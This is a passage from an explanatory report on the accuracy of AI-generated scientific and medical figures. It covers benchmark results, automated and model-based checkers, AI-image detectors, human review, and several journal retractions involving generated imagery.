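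In August 2026, Wu and colleagues ran newer systems on the same 292 diagrams. GPT-Image-2 scored 41.6 overall, Nano Banana Pro 22.4 and PaperBanana 50.3. Nano Banana Pro and PaperBanana had scored 43.2 and 60.2 in January, but the scores aren't comparable because the follow-up used a newer judge and removed details from the captions. The rankings within each test are more useful. OpenAI's generator was far behind Nano Banana Pro in January, and its successor was well ahead in August.

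*AIBench* (Liao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests each diagram with specific questions instead of comparing it with a human drawing. For each of 300 AI papers from 2025, a language model drafted multiple-choice questions about what a diagram of the paper's method should show. Human experts reviewed the questions, leaving 5,704. A VLM then answered them from the picture alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

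| Diagrams | Components | Connections | Stages | Overall purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 87.8 | 74.8 | 82.7 | 88.5 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 66.2 | 50.9 | 56.0 | 77.6 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 23.4 | 24.8 | 52.6 | 46.5 |
| Papers' own figures | 82.7 | 58.0 | 79.6 | 79.1 |

Nano Banana Pro scored higher than the papers' own figures in every category, by almost 17 points on connections. Liao and colleagues suggest that human authors leave out what readers in the field take for granted, whereas the best generators try to show everything the text describes. A wrong answer can therefore come from a reasonable omission, a real error or a misreading by the VLM, so a score of 74.8 doesn't mean that a quarter of the arrows were wrong. The result also suggests that human drawings are a weaker standard than PaperBananaBench assumes, at least for completeness.

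Still, questions about connections had the fewest correct answers for both Nano Banana Pro and the human figures. The connection score was somewhat higher, at 79.7, when Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, wrote the diagrams as SVG code, but the appearance score was 43.1, compared with 55.0 for Nano Banana Pro.

### SciDraw-Bench

Both of those tests use AI papers. SciDraw-Bench, which Chen published in June 2026, has 32 tasks from ten disciplines, four for each of eight types of figure. Each task comes with a specification instead of a reference drawing. The specification lists the labels, relations and components a correct figure must contain, the conventions it should follow, and anything it must avoid. The one for a CAR-T cell diagram, for example, requires the relation "scFv binds HER2" and rules out photorealistic micrographs.

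Chen's pilot compared three systems on one task of each type. SciDraw AI, the illustration service that spelled the mTOR pathway's labels correctly, scored 0.91 out of 1 overall. Qwen-Image scored 0.64, and Ideogram v3, a generator that specialises in text, scored 0.57.

SciDraw AI scored 0.74 on text fidelity and 0.98 on each of the other three dimensions (semantic correctness, structure and conventions). No system did very well on text, which Chen describes as the hardest dimension for all of them, but the two weaker generators scored even lower on structure and conventions.

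Text fidelity is also a lenient measure. Most of the score is the share of required labels that appear in the image, and a label counts as present if less than 30% of it differs from the correct spelling. "PI3P", a lipid, would count as a match for "PI3K", an enzyme, because only one of the four characters differs. "mTJRC1" would likewise match "mTORC1". The rest of the score depends on how many characters are wrong, so a single wrong letter lowers it only slightly, even if it changes the label's meaning.

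The ranking deserves little weight. Each system produced only 16 images, and Chen had not yet checked the automatic scores against human ratings. Chen left GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro out of the pilot, and acknowledges that strong commercial models can match SciDraw AI on several types of figure. SciDraw AI can run on different image models, and Chen doesn't name the one used in the test, so its lead may come from a better image model rather than its special instructions for scientific figures.

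The benchmark also shares its name with the winning product. Chen, the paper's only author, lists no affiliation and doesn't say whether they have a connection with SciDraw AI. Independent researchers would need to repeat the comparison before anyone relied on it to choose a product.

### Anatomy and surgery

Medical researchers have run larger tests with human experts, but mostly on old generators. *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies that directly evaluated generated medical or anatomical images.

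In one of these studies, from 2024, Temsah and colleagues asked 33 health professionals to rate 110 DALL-E 3 pictures of normal hearts and hearts with birth defects. The raters judged 80.8% anatomically incorrect or fabricated and 78.1% unusable for medical education, and they found incorrect text in 85.2%. These appear to be percentages of the 3,630 individual ratings, because no whole number of images out of 110 gives 80.8%.

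Two other studies from 2024 included human-made illustrations for comparison. For corneal transplants, the human-made illustrations scored 97.1%, DALL-E 3 scored 29.2%, and a specialised medical illustration system scored 37.5%. For laser eye surgery, the human-made illustrations scored 95.6%, DALL-E 3 scored 32.8%, and the specialised system scored 38.9%.

Duggan, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) used six image generators to make 1,500 labelled pictures of operations for five hand conditions, with 50 pictures for each combination of generator and condition. Three reviewers found at least some fabricated anatomy in 99.8% of the pictures (*Limitations of Artificial Intelligence Generated Images for Hand Surgery Patient Education*).

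Some of the pictures counted in that percentage had only an extra vessel or a small fragment of bone, while others no longer resembled a human hand. DALL-E averaged 0.96 out of 2 for avoiding fabrication. A score of 1 meant that the invented structures did not distract from the picture, so most of them were probably minor.

The hand pictures also looked much better than they were. Four of the six generators scored at least 1.99 out of 2 for detail and clarity, but none averaged more than 0.89 for legible labels. Duggan and colleagues don't give the generators' version numbers, and they assumed a perfect score for the human standard instead of having reviewers grade human drawings.

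A study of the head also found that generated images could look right but be inaccurate. In *A Validity Analysis of Text-to-Image Generative Artificial Intelligence Models for Craniofacial Anatomy*, Haider, Prabha and colleagues (2025) had four reviewers rate 736 images from DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6.0 and two other generators. DALL-E 3 scored highest for anatomical detail, with only 2.79 out of 5. Its heads had nearly the same proportions as those in a standard atlas. For example, the ratio of width to length was 80.9% in the generated heads and 80.0% in the atlas. But all four generators made serious mistakes in nerves, blood vessels, muscle attachments and the openings in the skull. The reviewers did not score labels because earlier research and their own experience suggested that generated labels were generally unreliable.

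These results are now mostly of historical interest because DALL-E 3 is several releases behind OpenAI's current generators, but people still use them as evidence about current systems. Kawalec-Rutkowska and Simka (2026) argue in *Beyond Pattern Recognition* that contemporary models persistently invent anatomical structures. They draw on their experience of teaching anatomy but report no new measurements, and many of the studies they cite tested DALL-E 3 and other generators of that period. Their conclusion may be right, but it needs newer evidence.

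The medical tests from 2026 are too small or too different from one another to show how often generated images are wrong. Wang, Song and colleagues reviewed 15 studies and conclude that their topics, prompts, model versions and methods differ too much to combine the results into a single accuracy estimate. One study used 12 images of the heart, kidney and brain from four services. Gemini did best on complex structures, but accuracy fell as the anatomy became more complicated. Another study compared six generators and found large differences between models and between parts of the body.

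Other recent tests involve imitations of evidence images. In *Widely available, general-purpose generative AI applications for radiology education*, radiologists rated children's scans that GPT-5 had generated for 22 scenarios. At least one radiologist considered at least one image good enough for teaching in 19 scenarios, but more than three-quarters of them agreed on an image in only four. *Introducing Artificial Intelligence into Surgical Practice for Cancer Care* compared pictures of three skin cancers that ChatGPT and Gemini made in August 2026, and rated ChatGPT's as more accurate. Neither test is much evidence about labelled diagrams, where the main risk is a wrong name or connection.

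### Figures from the natural sciences

*Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) describes a test based on 1,300 explanatory figures from Nature Portfolio journals, in fields ranging from materials science to medicine. Specialists with doctorates wrote a request for each figure, and nine generators drew it in April 2026. An older test, SridBench, also covers several disciplines, but it dates from May 2025, before these generators came out.

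The newer test divides each figure into elements (objects, labels, relations and layout). Excluding layout, the average number of elements per request ranges from 41 for single-panel figures in physics and materials science to 68 for multi-panel figures in biology and medicine. An automatic judge checks each element. The table shows the average credit for required elements, where 1 is perfect.

| Generator | Objects | Labels | Relations | Layout |
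|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

A label gets credit only if it matches the required text exactly, so a correct label in slightly different words can score zero. The label scores therefore don't mean that GPT-Image-2 misspelled 61% of its labels. The relation scores are more worrying because they already include partial credit. A relation that the judge accepts as present earns half a point for the right type and half for the right direction, so an arrow that shows activation in place of inhibition could still earn half a point.

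The test also measures unsupported additions. About one in seven of the relations that GPT-Image-2 drew, and about half of the labels, had no basis in either the request or the original figure. The strict matching may inflate the share for labels, since a reworded label could count as both missing and unsupported.

Rewriting the requests in a more structured form barely changed GPT-Image-2's total for required elements, which went from 0.663 to 0.666. FLUX.2 [dev]'s total rose more, from 0.515 to 0.547, but the model also added more unsupported material. All nine generators did worse as the number of elements grew, with GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro declining the least.

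### Good parts and bad wholes

Average scores for elements don't show how many figures are entirely right. *GenExam* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring this, using 1,000 drawing tasks in the style of university-level exams. Each task has about seven scoring points, such as "Does the molecule contain exactly 8 carbon atoms?" An image passes only if it satisfies every point and also gets full marks for spelling, logical consistency and readability, though the judge may ignore tiny flaws in those three areas. A partial score gives credit for whatever the image gets right.

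| Generator | Images that pass | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 70.2% | 93.0 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 42.5% | 81.5 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 13.1% | 62.2 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 2.4% | 42.3 |

GPT-Image-1.5 earned more than 80% of the available credit, yet most of its images failed. Pass rates also varied by subject. Nano Banana Pro passed 97.6% of history tasks, 75.6% of biology tasks, 60.2% of chemistry tasks and 55.6% of mathematics tasks.

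Much of the gap between the two columns arises because a figure is right only if every element in it is right. If a figure has *n* elements and each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole figure is right with probability *p*ⁿ. With 40 elements that are each 99% reliable, this is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so about one figure in three would contain an error.

| Reliability of each element | 10 elements | 40 elements | 68 elements |
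|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 3% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 93% |

Errors in real figures are probably not independent. If a planner misunderstands one step, for example, several arrows may be wrong together. The average number of errors stays the same, but they fall in fewer figures, so more figures are entirely right. At 99% reliability and 40 elements, the share of error-free figures could range from 60%, if no figure has more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors fall in the same few figures.

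The same arithmetic can roughly project exam results onto research figures. If Nano Banana Pro's 70.2% pass rate came from seven independent scoring points, each point would be about 95% reliable. A figure with 40 equally reliable elements would be entirely right only 13% of the time. This projection is crude, because a pass also depends on the three general marks, and an element of a research figure may be easier or harder than an exam point. But it suggests that the 70.2% pass rate is a poor guide to accuracy on dense figures.

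Generating several drafts improves the odds of getting a correct image. If each draft has a 67% chance of being right, and the drafts fail independently, at least one of four will be right about 99% of the time. The author still has to work out which drafts are right. Drafts from the same model may also share a mistake, particularly if they all follow the same faulty description.

### What has improved and what remains unmeasured

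Leading generators have improved quickly. On Wang, Yin and colleagues' exam, the pass rate rose from 13.1% for GPT-Image-1 to 42.5% for GPT-Image-1.5. Both GPT-Image-1.5 and Nano Banana Pro had almost perfect spelling and readability. The heart and hand studies therefore almost certainly understate what a good generator can do now. Openly available models remain far behind on the same exam.

Generated figures have improved less in the relations they show than in their layout. In *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise*, GPT-Image-2 scored 0.89 for layout, up from 0.71 for GPT-Image-1.5, but its relation score rose only from 0.53 to 0.57. Label scores also barely changed. If that pattern continues, readers will find it harder to judge a figure's accuracy from how well organised it looks.

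None of these tests covers the image models OpenAI released in September and November 2026, so current error rates could be lower. Nearly all the tests also measure raw output, whereas a careful author would discard bad drafts and correct the best one before publishing.

None of the studies measures how often generated figures in published papers are wrong. That rate could be much lower than the rate for raw output if authors check their figures well. But authors will tend to catch garbled words and miss subtle errors in relations, so the mistakes that reach print may be the hardest for readers to notice. To measure the rate, researchers would need to identify the published figures that a model drew and compare each one with its paper. They would also need to check human-drawn figures the same way, because those contain mistakes too, and compare the two rates to see how much risk the generators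 add.

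## Can software find the errors?

Software can find many wrong or missing labels, but it is much less reliable at checking arrows. An automatic checker has to work out what an image shows before it can compare that with the source. If it misreads the image, it may overlook an error or report one that isn't there.

### Reading the labels

The simplest checkers use text recognition, which turns the lettering in an image into text, and compare the result with a list of expected labels. This can reveal a missing label, a misspelling such as "mTJRC1", or a box whose label isn't on the list.

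Someone has to decide how close a match must be. Exact matching flags harmless rewordings as errors, while a looser rule can miss real errors, as Chen's does when it accepts "PI3P" for "PI3K". Exact matching is usually better for technical names, because a false alarm takes a few seconds to check and a missed error may reach print.

Text recognition alone can't check relations. It would pass the faulty pathway figure described earlier, in which every name is right but one relation is inverted, one arrow is missing and another is invented.

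### Recovering the arrows

Software can check relations by converting a picture into a graph of boxes and arrows. *SciFlow-Bench* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests generated figures this way, using 500 diagrams from research papers. Its software detects the boxes and arrows and reads the text in both the paper's own figure and the generated one, then compares the two graphs. An arrow counts as correct only if it joins the right boxes in the right direction.

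This method could catch the missing and invented arrows in the pathway figure. Like the path score that Liang and You devised, it would probably miss the inverted relation.

The path score is also limited because it compares only boxes whose labels match in both diagrams. If a generator garbles "AKT" beyond recognition, the path score excludes the arrows to and from AKT, though the separate score for boxes still falls.

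Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested how well their software reads diagrams by comparing its graphs with graphs that people had corrected or drawn up. In the table, precision is the share of the software's arrows that people also found, and recall is the share of people's arrows that the software found.

| Images | Boxes, F1 | Arrows, precision | Arrows, recall | Arrows, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures from papers | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
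| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Graphviz (rendered from code) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

If Gemini 3 Pro Image drew a figure with 20 correct arrows, the software, at these rates, would find 15 of them and report about eight others that aren't in the picture. An author who compared its output with a correct list of relations would see about 13 apparent errors. Some would come in pairs, since one misread arrow can look like both a missing arrow and an invented one.

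The software did best on Graphviz diagrams, which have clear lines. People need the checker least for these diagrams, because an author who has the code can read the connections directly from it.

The benchmark's reference graphs also come from this software, and people checked only a sample of 100. Each comparison is therefore between two imperfect readings. Averages over hundreds of figures may still be useful for ranking generators, but the result for a single figure is weak evidence.

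Software can score a diagram's general resemblance without reading its arrows, but these scores can miss obvious faults. According to Liang and You, removing every connection from a diagram lowers its CLIPScore, but changing the layout from vertical to horizontal can restore part of the lost score.

### Asking a model for a verdict

A VLM judge receives the image, the source and a rubric, and returns a score. It can in principle detect any kind of error, including an inverted relation, but an overall score doesn't show whether the model checked every arrow.

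Zhu and colleagues tested their judge, Gemini-3-Pro, on 50 generated diagrams. The judge and two researchers each compared every diagram with its human-drawn counterpart and chose a winner or a tie. The researchers discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

Zhu and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which describes how similarly two judges order a set of items. For every pair of diagrams, it asks whether both judges gave the higher score to the same one. If they did, the pair is concordant, and if they gave opposite orders, it is discordant. In the simplest version:

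tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means identical orders, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.43 would mean that the judges agreed on the order of 71.5% of the pairs of diagrams, compared with 50% by chance. But with 50 diagrams and only three possible scores (0, 50 and 100), there must have been many ties, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

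Tau was 0.43 for faithfulness, 0.57 for conciseness, 0.45 for readability and 0.41 for aesthetics. Zhu and colleagues call these correlations strong because statistical references generally treat a tau above 0.4 as relatively strong agreement, but that convention wasn't designed for checking figures. Moderate agreement can be enough to rank systems over 292 diagrams, because many individual mistakes average out, but it isn't enough to clear one figure for publication. With only 50 cases, the true tau for faithfulness could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.6.

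The judge's agreement with GPT-5 on faithfulness was also 0.43. This is weaker support than agreement with people, because two models may miss the same errors.

Tau also doesn't measure leniency. A judge that scored every figure too generously could still have a perfect tau if it ranked them correctly. The two 2024 studies of eye surgery illustrations mentioned earlier show why this matters. In *Assessment of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models in Creating Medical Illustrations*, Moin, Nasir and colleagues (2024) had four reviewers and ChatGPT-4o score pictures of corneal transplants on the same 15-point scale.

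| Illustrations | Four reviewers | ChatGPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 4.38 | 10 |
| Specialised illustration tool | 5.63 | 10 |
| Made by people | 14.56 | 15 |

ChatGPT-4o scored the human-made illustrations higher than the generated ones, as the reviewers did. But it still gave two-thirds of the available points to the generated pictures, all of which had extra irises or whole eyes inside an eye. It gave the same total to the generated pictures for each of the four procedures, so its scores wouldn't help anyone choose the best one.

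In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Generated Illustrations* (2024), Petroff, Nasir and colleagues found the same pattern for laser eye surgery. ChatGPT-4o gave the generated images an average of 2 out of 3 in each category, while four surgeons who didn't know where the images came from gave 1.07. This is not an independent confirmation, because the two studies share most of their authors, and both cover only a few images. They also tested a model that is now old, and a current one may give lower scores. Wang, Song and colleagues nevertheless cite the corneal study in their 2026 review and conclude that VLMs can flag obvious mismatches but cannot guarantee accuracy.

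### Narrower questions

Judges may do better when each question is small. In the tests of PaperBanana-Interact, a Gemini model decided whether a figure met each item on a list, such as whether certain sequences were "stacked vertically". Wu and colleagues compared its answers on 200 requirements with those of a human evaluator and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.812. Kappa adjusts for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

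kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Wu and colleagues describe 0.812 as near-perfect.

The scores of 0.812 and 0.43 can't be compared directly, because kappa measures whether two judges give the same answer, while tau measures whether they produce the same order. The tests also differed in other ways. Wu and colleagues used a newer judge, and one of them was the evaluator. Their requirements also cover layout and appearance, and the colour of a box is easier to see than where an arrow ends.

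The kappa may also depend on very few failures. The 200 requirements came from figures that had gone through five rounds of revision, after which the judge considered 94.2% of all requirements satisfied. If the rate was similar in the sample, only about 12 requirements failed, and a kappa of 0.812 corresponds to about four disagreements. Two more disagreements would have lowered it to roughly 0.73. When Wu and colleagues compared two models as judges on another system's figures, kappa was 0.663.

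PaperBanana-Interact gives better evidence about narrow questions. Its critic normally must comment separately on each user request, on faithfulness and on presentation. Without this structure, the share of new requests satisfied at once fell from 77.2% to 72.3%, far more than the variation between repeated runs. The quality score fell from 61.2 to 58.9, which could be chance. Separate questions therefore seem to help a system follow requests, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect on factual errors.

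Sun and colleagues also used a checklist to judge edited figures, with 2,628 questions across the 364 pairs in their collection. They argue that limiting a model to a few permitted answers makes it more precise and shows which item failed. Narrow questions probably account for some of the difference between the two agreement scores. To find out how much, researchers would need to have the same people and the same model judge the same figures both ways.

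A checklist covers only what its author thought to ask, so it can miss an invented arrow. A general question about unsupported arrows could catch one, but the model would have to trace every arrow to answer.

A critic inside a drawing system has the same limits as a judge, and its mistakes also affect the figure. PaperBanana's Critic often misses connectivity errors, so its approval is weak evidence that the arrows are right. Repeated objections from a critic may be more informative. In PaperBanana-Interact, 22% of revisions reached the ten-round limit without the critic's approval, and an author could reasonably inspect those figures first.

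### How the test set-up changes a score

Nano Banana Pro's overall score on the PaperBanana test diagrams fell from 43.2 in January 2026 to 22.4 in August, when Wu and colleagues used a newer judge and simpler captions. PaperBanana's own score fell by only about ten points. Random variation is unlikely to explain the larger drop, since five repeated runs of PaperBanana-Interact had a standard deviation of only 1.8.

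The newer judge may have been stricter. The simpler captions may also have made the figures worse by giving the generators less guidance. Without a test that changes the judge and the captions separately, nobody can say how much each contributed.

The scoring rule may have changed too. In January, faithfulness and readability counted first. Wu and colleagues describe a rule with conciseness in place of readability, although they also state that they used the original evaluation prompt. If the scoring followed their description, it favoured PaperBanana, which in January had scored 80.7 for conciseness and 51.4 for readability.

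A score of this kind therefore can't serve as a fixed standard, such as a rule that any generator above 40 is accurate enough.

### Finding an error in a whole paper

The checkers described so far are given the figure to examine. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find a bad figure without that help. It used 31 complete manuscripts in which peer reviewers had documented a contradiction between the text and a figure or table. In one, according to the caption, a particular set-up took text as input, but the diagram showed a photograph going into it.

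Six models reviewed the manuscripts: three from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano), two from Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro and the lighter Flash-Lite), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic. The models received a prompt for a thorough peer review, with no mention that the paper contained an error. Two other model runs then graded each review against the documented contradiction. The table shows the results for the 1,445 reviews.

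| Result | Share of reviews |
|---|---|
| Did not mention the flawed figure | 39.4% |
| Mentioned it without raising a concern | 34.2% |
| Raised a concern that the graders did not accept | 23.2% |
| Identified the contradiction, according to the graders | 3.3% |

The models' reviews mentioned the flawed figure 60.6% of the time, but a mention doesn't show that the model detected a problem. In a matched comparison, reviews mentioned flawed figures 57.9% of the time and the nearest sound figures 53.6% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. Half of the reviews used pages with a border drawn around a figure, and a border around the flawed figure made no clear difference.

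The researchers then ran a controlled comparison on the same 31 papers, with 186 reviews for each version of the task.

| Version of the task | Contradictions identified |
|---|---|
| Ordinary request for a review | 4.3% |
| Instruction to check for contradictions | 7.0% |
| Flawed figure named | 20.4% |
| Flawed figure named, with the instruction | 17.2% |
| Model chose which figures to check | 4.8% |

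Naming the figure, without mentioning that it was flawed, raised the rate by 16 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 24). The general instruction had no clear effect. Naming the figure raised the rate from 16.1% to 45.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0% to 19.4% for GPT-5.4, but the rate for GPT-5 nano stayed at 0%.

When the models themselves chose which figures to check, they ranked the figures by importance to the paper's claims and checked the top three. The top three included the flawed figure in only 34% of runs. Ranking by likelihood of error might have worked better, since an important figure isn't necessarily a flawed one.

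Even when the figure was named, the models missed about four contradictions in five. Many of the reviews that missed the contradiction discussed the right part of the figure but described a different problem. In 20 of the papers, the evidence for the contradiction was visible only in the figure, for example in the route of an arrow or the height of a bar. Models that received only the paper's text found none of these contradictions. They found 1.7% when given the full pages, and 15.8% when the figure was also named.

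An author who has just generated a figure knows which one to check, so the 20.4% result fits that case better than the 3.3%. An editor who screens whole submissions doesn't know where to look. But the study didn't measure how many false alarms either would get. Naming the figure raised the share of reviews that expressed a concern about it from 19.9% to 82.3%, but every named figure had a documented flaw, and a model might object almost as often to a correct one.

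The percentages are uncertain. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the open-ended reviews. They could settle 19 of the accepted diagnoses, and both confirmed only 10 of those. They didn't check any reviews from the controlled comparison, so the difference between its versions is reliable only if the graders were about equally lenient in each.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also produced 37 of the 47 accepted diagnoses in the open-ended reviews. One paper accounted for 10 of the 47, and the supposed contradiction between its table and figure may not be real, because they measured different things.

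The study used newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, only for grading and related checks, so the best models of late 2026 may find more errors than the models tested. It also used ordinary manuscripts rather than generated figures, and contradictions that authors overlooked before submission may be subtler than an image generator's typical mistakes.

### Detecting AI origin

Some software is designed to detect AI-generated images. *SciFigDetect* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine such detectors on 72,965 figures from papers and 150,807 imitations by Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-1.5. The detectors had been trained on other kinds of images, such as faces and natural scenes, and they classified most of the generated figures as real.

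The detector with the highest reported average accuracy, 53.7%, correctly classified 98.9% of the real figures but only 8.5% of the generated ones. Another detector identified the most generated figures, 15.3%, but flagged 11.3% of the real ones as generated.

Training a detector on scientific figures helps, but mainly with images from the generator that made the training figures. One detector trained on Nano Banana figures scored 97.6% on that generator's images and 28.4% on GPT's. Compression, blur and added noise also reduced accuracy, and figures can easily pick up all three as people copy and resize them.

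Even a perfect detector of this kind wouldn't find wrong arrows, because a generated diagram can match its source in every detail and a person can draw an arrow backwards. The *SciFigDetect* collection doesn't separate correct figures from incorrect ones. A reviewing model scored each generated figure for fidelity, appearance and logical coherence, and the researchers kept those with an average of at least 0.6. A figure could therefore qualify with scores of 0.3 for fidelity, 0.9 for appearance and 0.6 for coherence.

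Whether an image was made by AI matters much more for an evidence image, such as a micrograph, than for an explanatory diagram. A reliable detector would directly expose a fake micrograph. If it flagged a diagram, that might show that an author failed to disclose the use of AI, but somebody would still have to compare the diagram with its source to check for errors.

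## Is human review justified, and how well does it work?

When Zhu and colleagues called for human oversight of PaperBanana's figures, they didn't explain why people would do better than software. The argument for human review, in which somebody who can compare an image with its source checks its content, has four premises:

1. Image generators still get some figures wrong.
2. Automatic checkers miss some of the errors.
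3. A person who knows the source can catch errors that the checkers miss.
4. Somebody has to answer for a published figure, and software can't.

It follows that somebody who knows the source should check a generated figure before publication.

The tests described so far support the first two premises, at least for the generators and checkers that researchers have tried. The three premises together make a practical argument, but its strength depends on how many errors people catch. "Can catch" may mean that a careful person is able to find the error, which is easy to believe of a misplaced arrow, or that people usually do find it, which needs evidence.

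The fourth premise doesn't depend on error rates. COPE and the ICMJE, two organisations that set ethical standards for academic publishing, don't accept AI tools as authors. *Navigating the new frontier*, a review of AI in stroke care, explains that authorship carries accountability for the work, which an AI system cannot take on. Human authors therefore remain fully responsible for their paper's accuracy.

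Responsibility alone doesn't require a check, though, because an author could accept the blame for a figure without looking at it closely. The argument also needs the premise that people shouldn't vouch for a claim unless they have good reason to believe it. Generators draw arrows wrongly too often for an arrow's presence to be a good reason to believe what it shows. Comparing the arrow with the source provides a better reason.

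### Four failures in print

In February 2024, a Frontiers journal published a review article about stem cells in the testes, with three figures from Midjourney, an image generator. Somebody did look at the figures, although people often tell the story as if nobody did. One figure showed a rat with at least three apparent testicles, and the rat was the only thing in the picture labeled correctly, according to Gizmodo's *Science Journal That Published ‘Rat Dck’ AI Gibberish Speaks Out*. Readers shared the figures on social media, and Frontiers retracted the article three days after publishing it.

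The publisher's investigation found that one peer reviewer had raised valid concerns about the figures and asked for revisions, according to the *Frontiers statement concerning the article "Cellular functions of spermatogonial stem cells"* (2024). The authors did not respond, and the journal published the article anyway. Elisabeth Bik's first impression, in Science Integrity Digest's *The rat with the big balls and the enormous penis*, had been that neither the editor nor the two peer reviewers had looked at the figures at all.

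The other reviewer, Jingbo Dai of Northwestern University, told Vice that he reviewed only a paper's "scientific aspects". Because the authors had cited Midjourney, he thought the publisher should decide about the figures. Better Posters, a blog about visual communication in science, describes this as part of a wider academic habit of treating only the text as knowledge.

The authors had also skipped their own check. Frontiers' guidelines already required authors to verify generated figures, according to Popular Science's *A ridiculous AI-generated rat penis made it into a peer-reviewed journal*. The case gives some support to the third premise, because a reviewer with no special tools caught the problem. But the journal published the article without an answer to the reviewer's warning.

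In November 2025, *Scientific Reports* published a paper on diagnosing autism whose first figure showed a bicycle with a strange seat, a parent fused to a slab of concrete and the label "Factor Fexcectorn". The journal's editor-in-chief told No Breakthroughs, for its article *Riding the Autism Bicycle to Retraction Town*, that two independent reviewers had supported the paper after two rounds of review. He attributed the decision to publish to human error and said the journal was retracting the paper. Volunteers on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research, were the first to object publicly. You don't need to know anything about autism to see that "Fexcectorn" isn't a word, so this looks like a failure of attention rather than expertise.

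The New England Journal of Medicine case involved a smaller detail. On 18 April 2026, the journal published a photograph of black casts from the airways of an 87-year-old man with lung damage from a forest fire. A tape measure at the top of the picture showed their size. Retraction Watch's *NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery* (2026) reports that a PubPeer commenter noticed that the numbers between 30 and 40 included a 1, a 3, a 4 and a 9, with unreadable marks among them. The two authors then acknowledged using an AI tool to move the tape measure, which somebody had placed crookedly during emergency treatment. They retracted the report 11 days after publication.

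Xiangdong Mu, one of the authors, maintains that the scale is accurate and only the numbers were affected. Mu also told Retraction Watch that AI could easily have fixed the numbers, but that the authors had left them alone to keep the data authentic. Fixing them would have left the commenter much less to notice without making the tape any more genuine. A tool that redraws a ruler can also change its size relative to everything else in the picture, and the surest way to check is to compare the result with the original photograph. The authors had that photograph before they submitted the report, but readers had only the altered version and could judge little more than whether the numbers made sense.

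The fourth case is a commentary on immune tissue in the ageing brain, which PNAS published in September 2025 and retracted on 6 July 2026. According to *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026), the commentary's authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed IDs, the numbers that identify papers in a biomedical database, into formatted references, most of which did not exist. They had also generated the first figure with AI, which broke the journal's rules. PNAS retracted the commentary after the editors became aware of the references. 李 and 梅 report no error in the figure's content, so the case isn't evidence that anyone missed a wrong label or arrow.

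It does show how easily authors can skip a check. A PubMed ID leads straight to the paper's record, so comparing a dozen or so references with the database would have taken a few minutes. Tracing the arrows in a figure takes more concentration, so authors who don't check their references can hardly be relied on to check their figures.

About one in 277 biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Journals had neither retracted nor corrected 98.4% of the affected papers when the analysis came out, according to 李 and 梅.

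Retractions are also a poor sample of errors in figures, because they favour errors that non-specialists can recognise. The figures that attracted attention contained impossible anatomy, invented words or numbers out of order. An arrow wrongly showing that PTEN activates PIP3 would not have attracted the same attention. Successful checks also go unrecorded, because an author who notices a bad figure and redraws it has no reason to report it. The four cases therefore show some of the ways review fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

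### Recognising a fake

In some recent experiments, human reviewers appear to do very poorly. Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, collected 52 genuine images from 16 published studies, including western blots and images of tumours grown under the skin of laboratory animals. They used ChatGPT Images 2.0 to alter each image so that it appeared to show the opposite result, for example by reversing the trend in a protein while preserving the background. They usually needed 5 to 10 attempts per image and kept only the successes.

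Twenty-four researchers with doctorates, all active peer reviewers familiar with such images, then tried to tell the forged images from the real ones. Their average accuracy was 50.5%, about the same as chance. On average, they judged 38.5% of the forgeries to be forged, and the same percentage of the genuine images. The share of images judged to be forged varied widely between reviewers, but their accuracy varied much less.

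The test was hard because the reviewers had no training in detecting forgeries and the images that ChatGPT had altered badly had already been discarded. A journal would face a similar test, since a dishonest author would also discard the failures. Luo and colleagues caution against applying the result to other kinds of image. The best of three commercial detectors did better than the reviewers, but not well enough to rely on.

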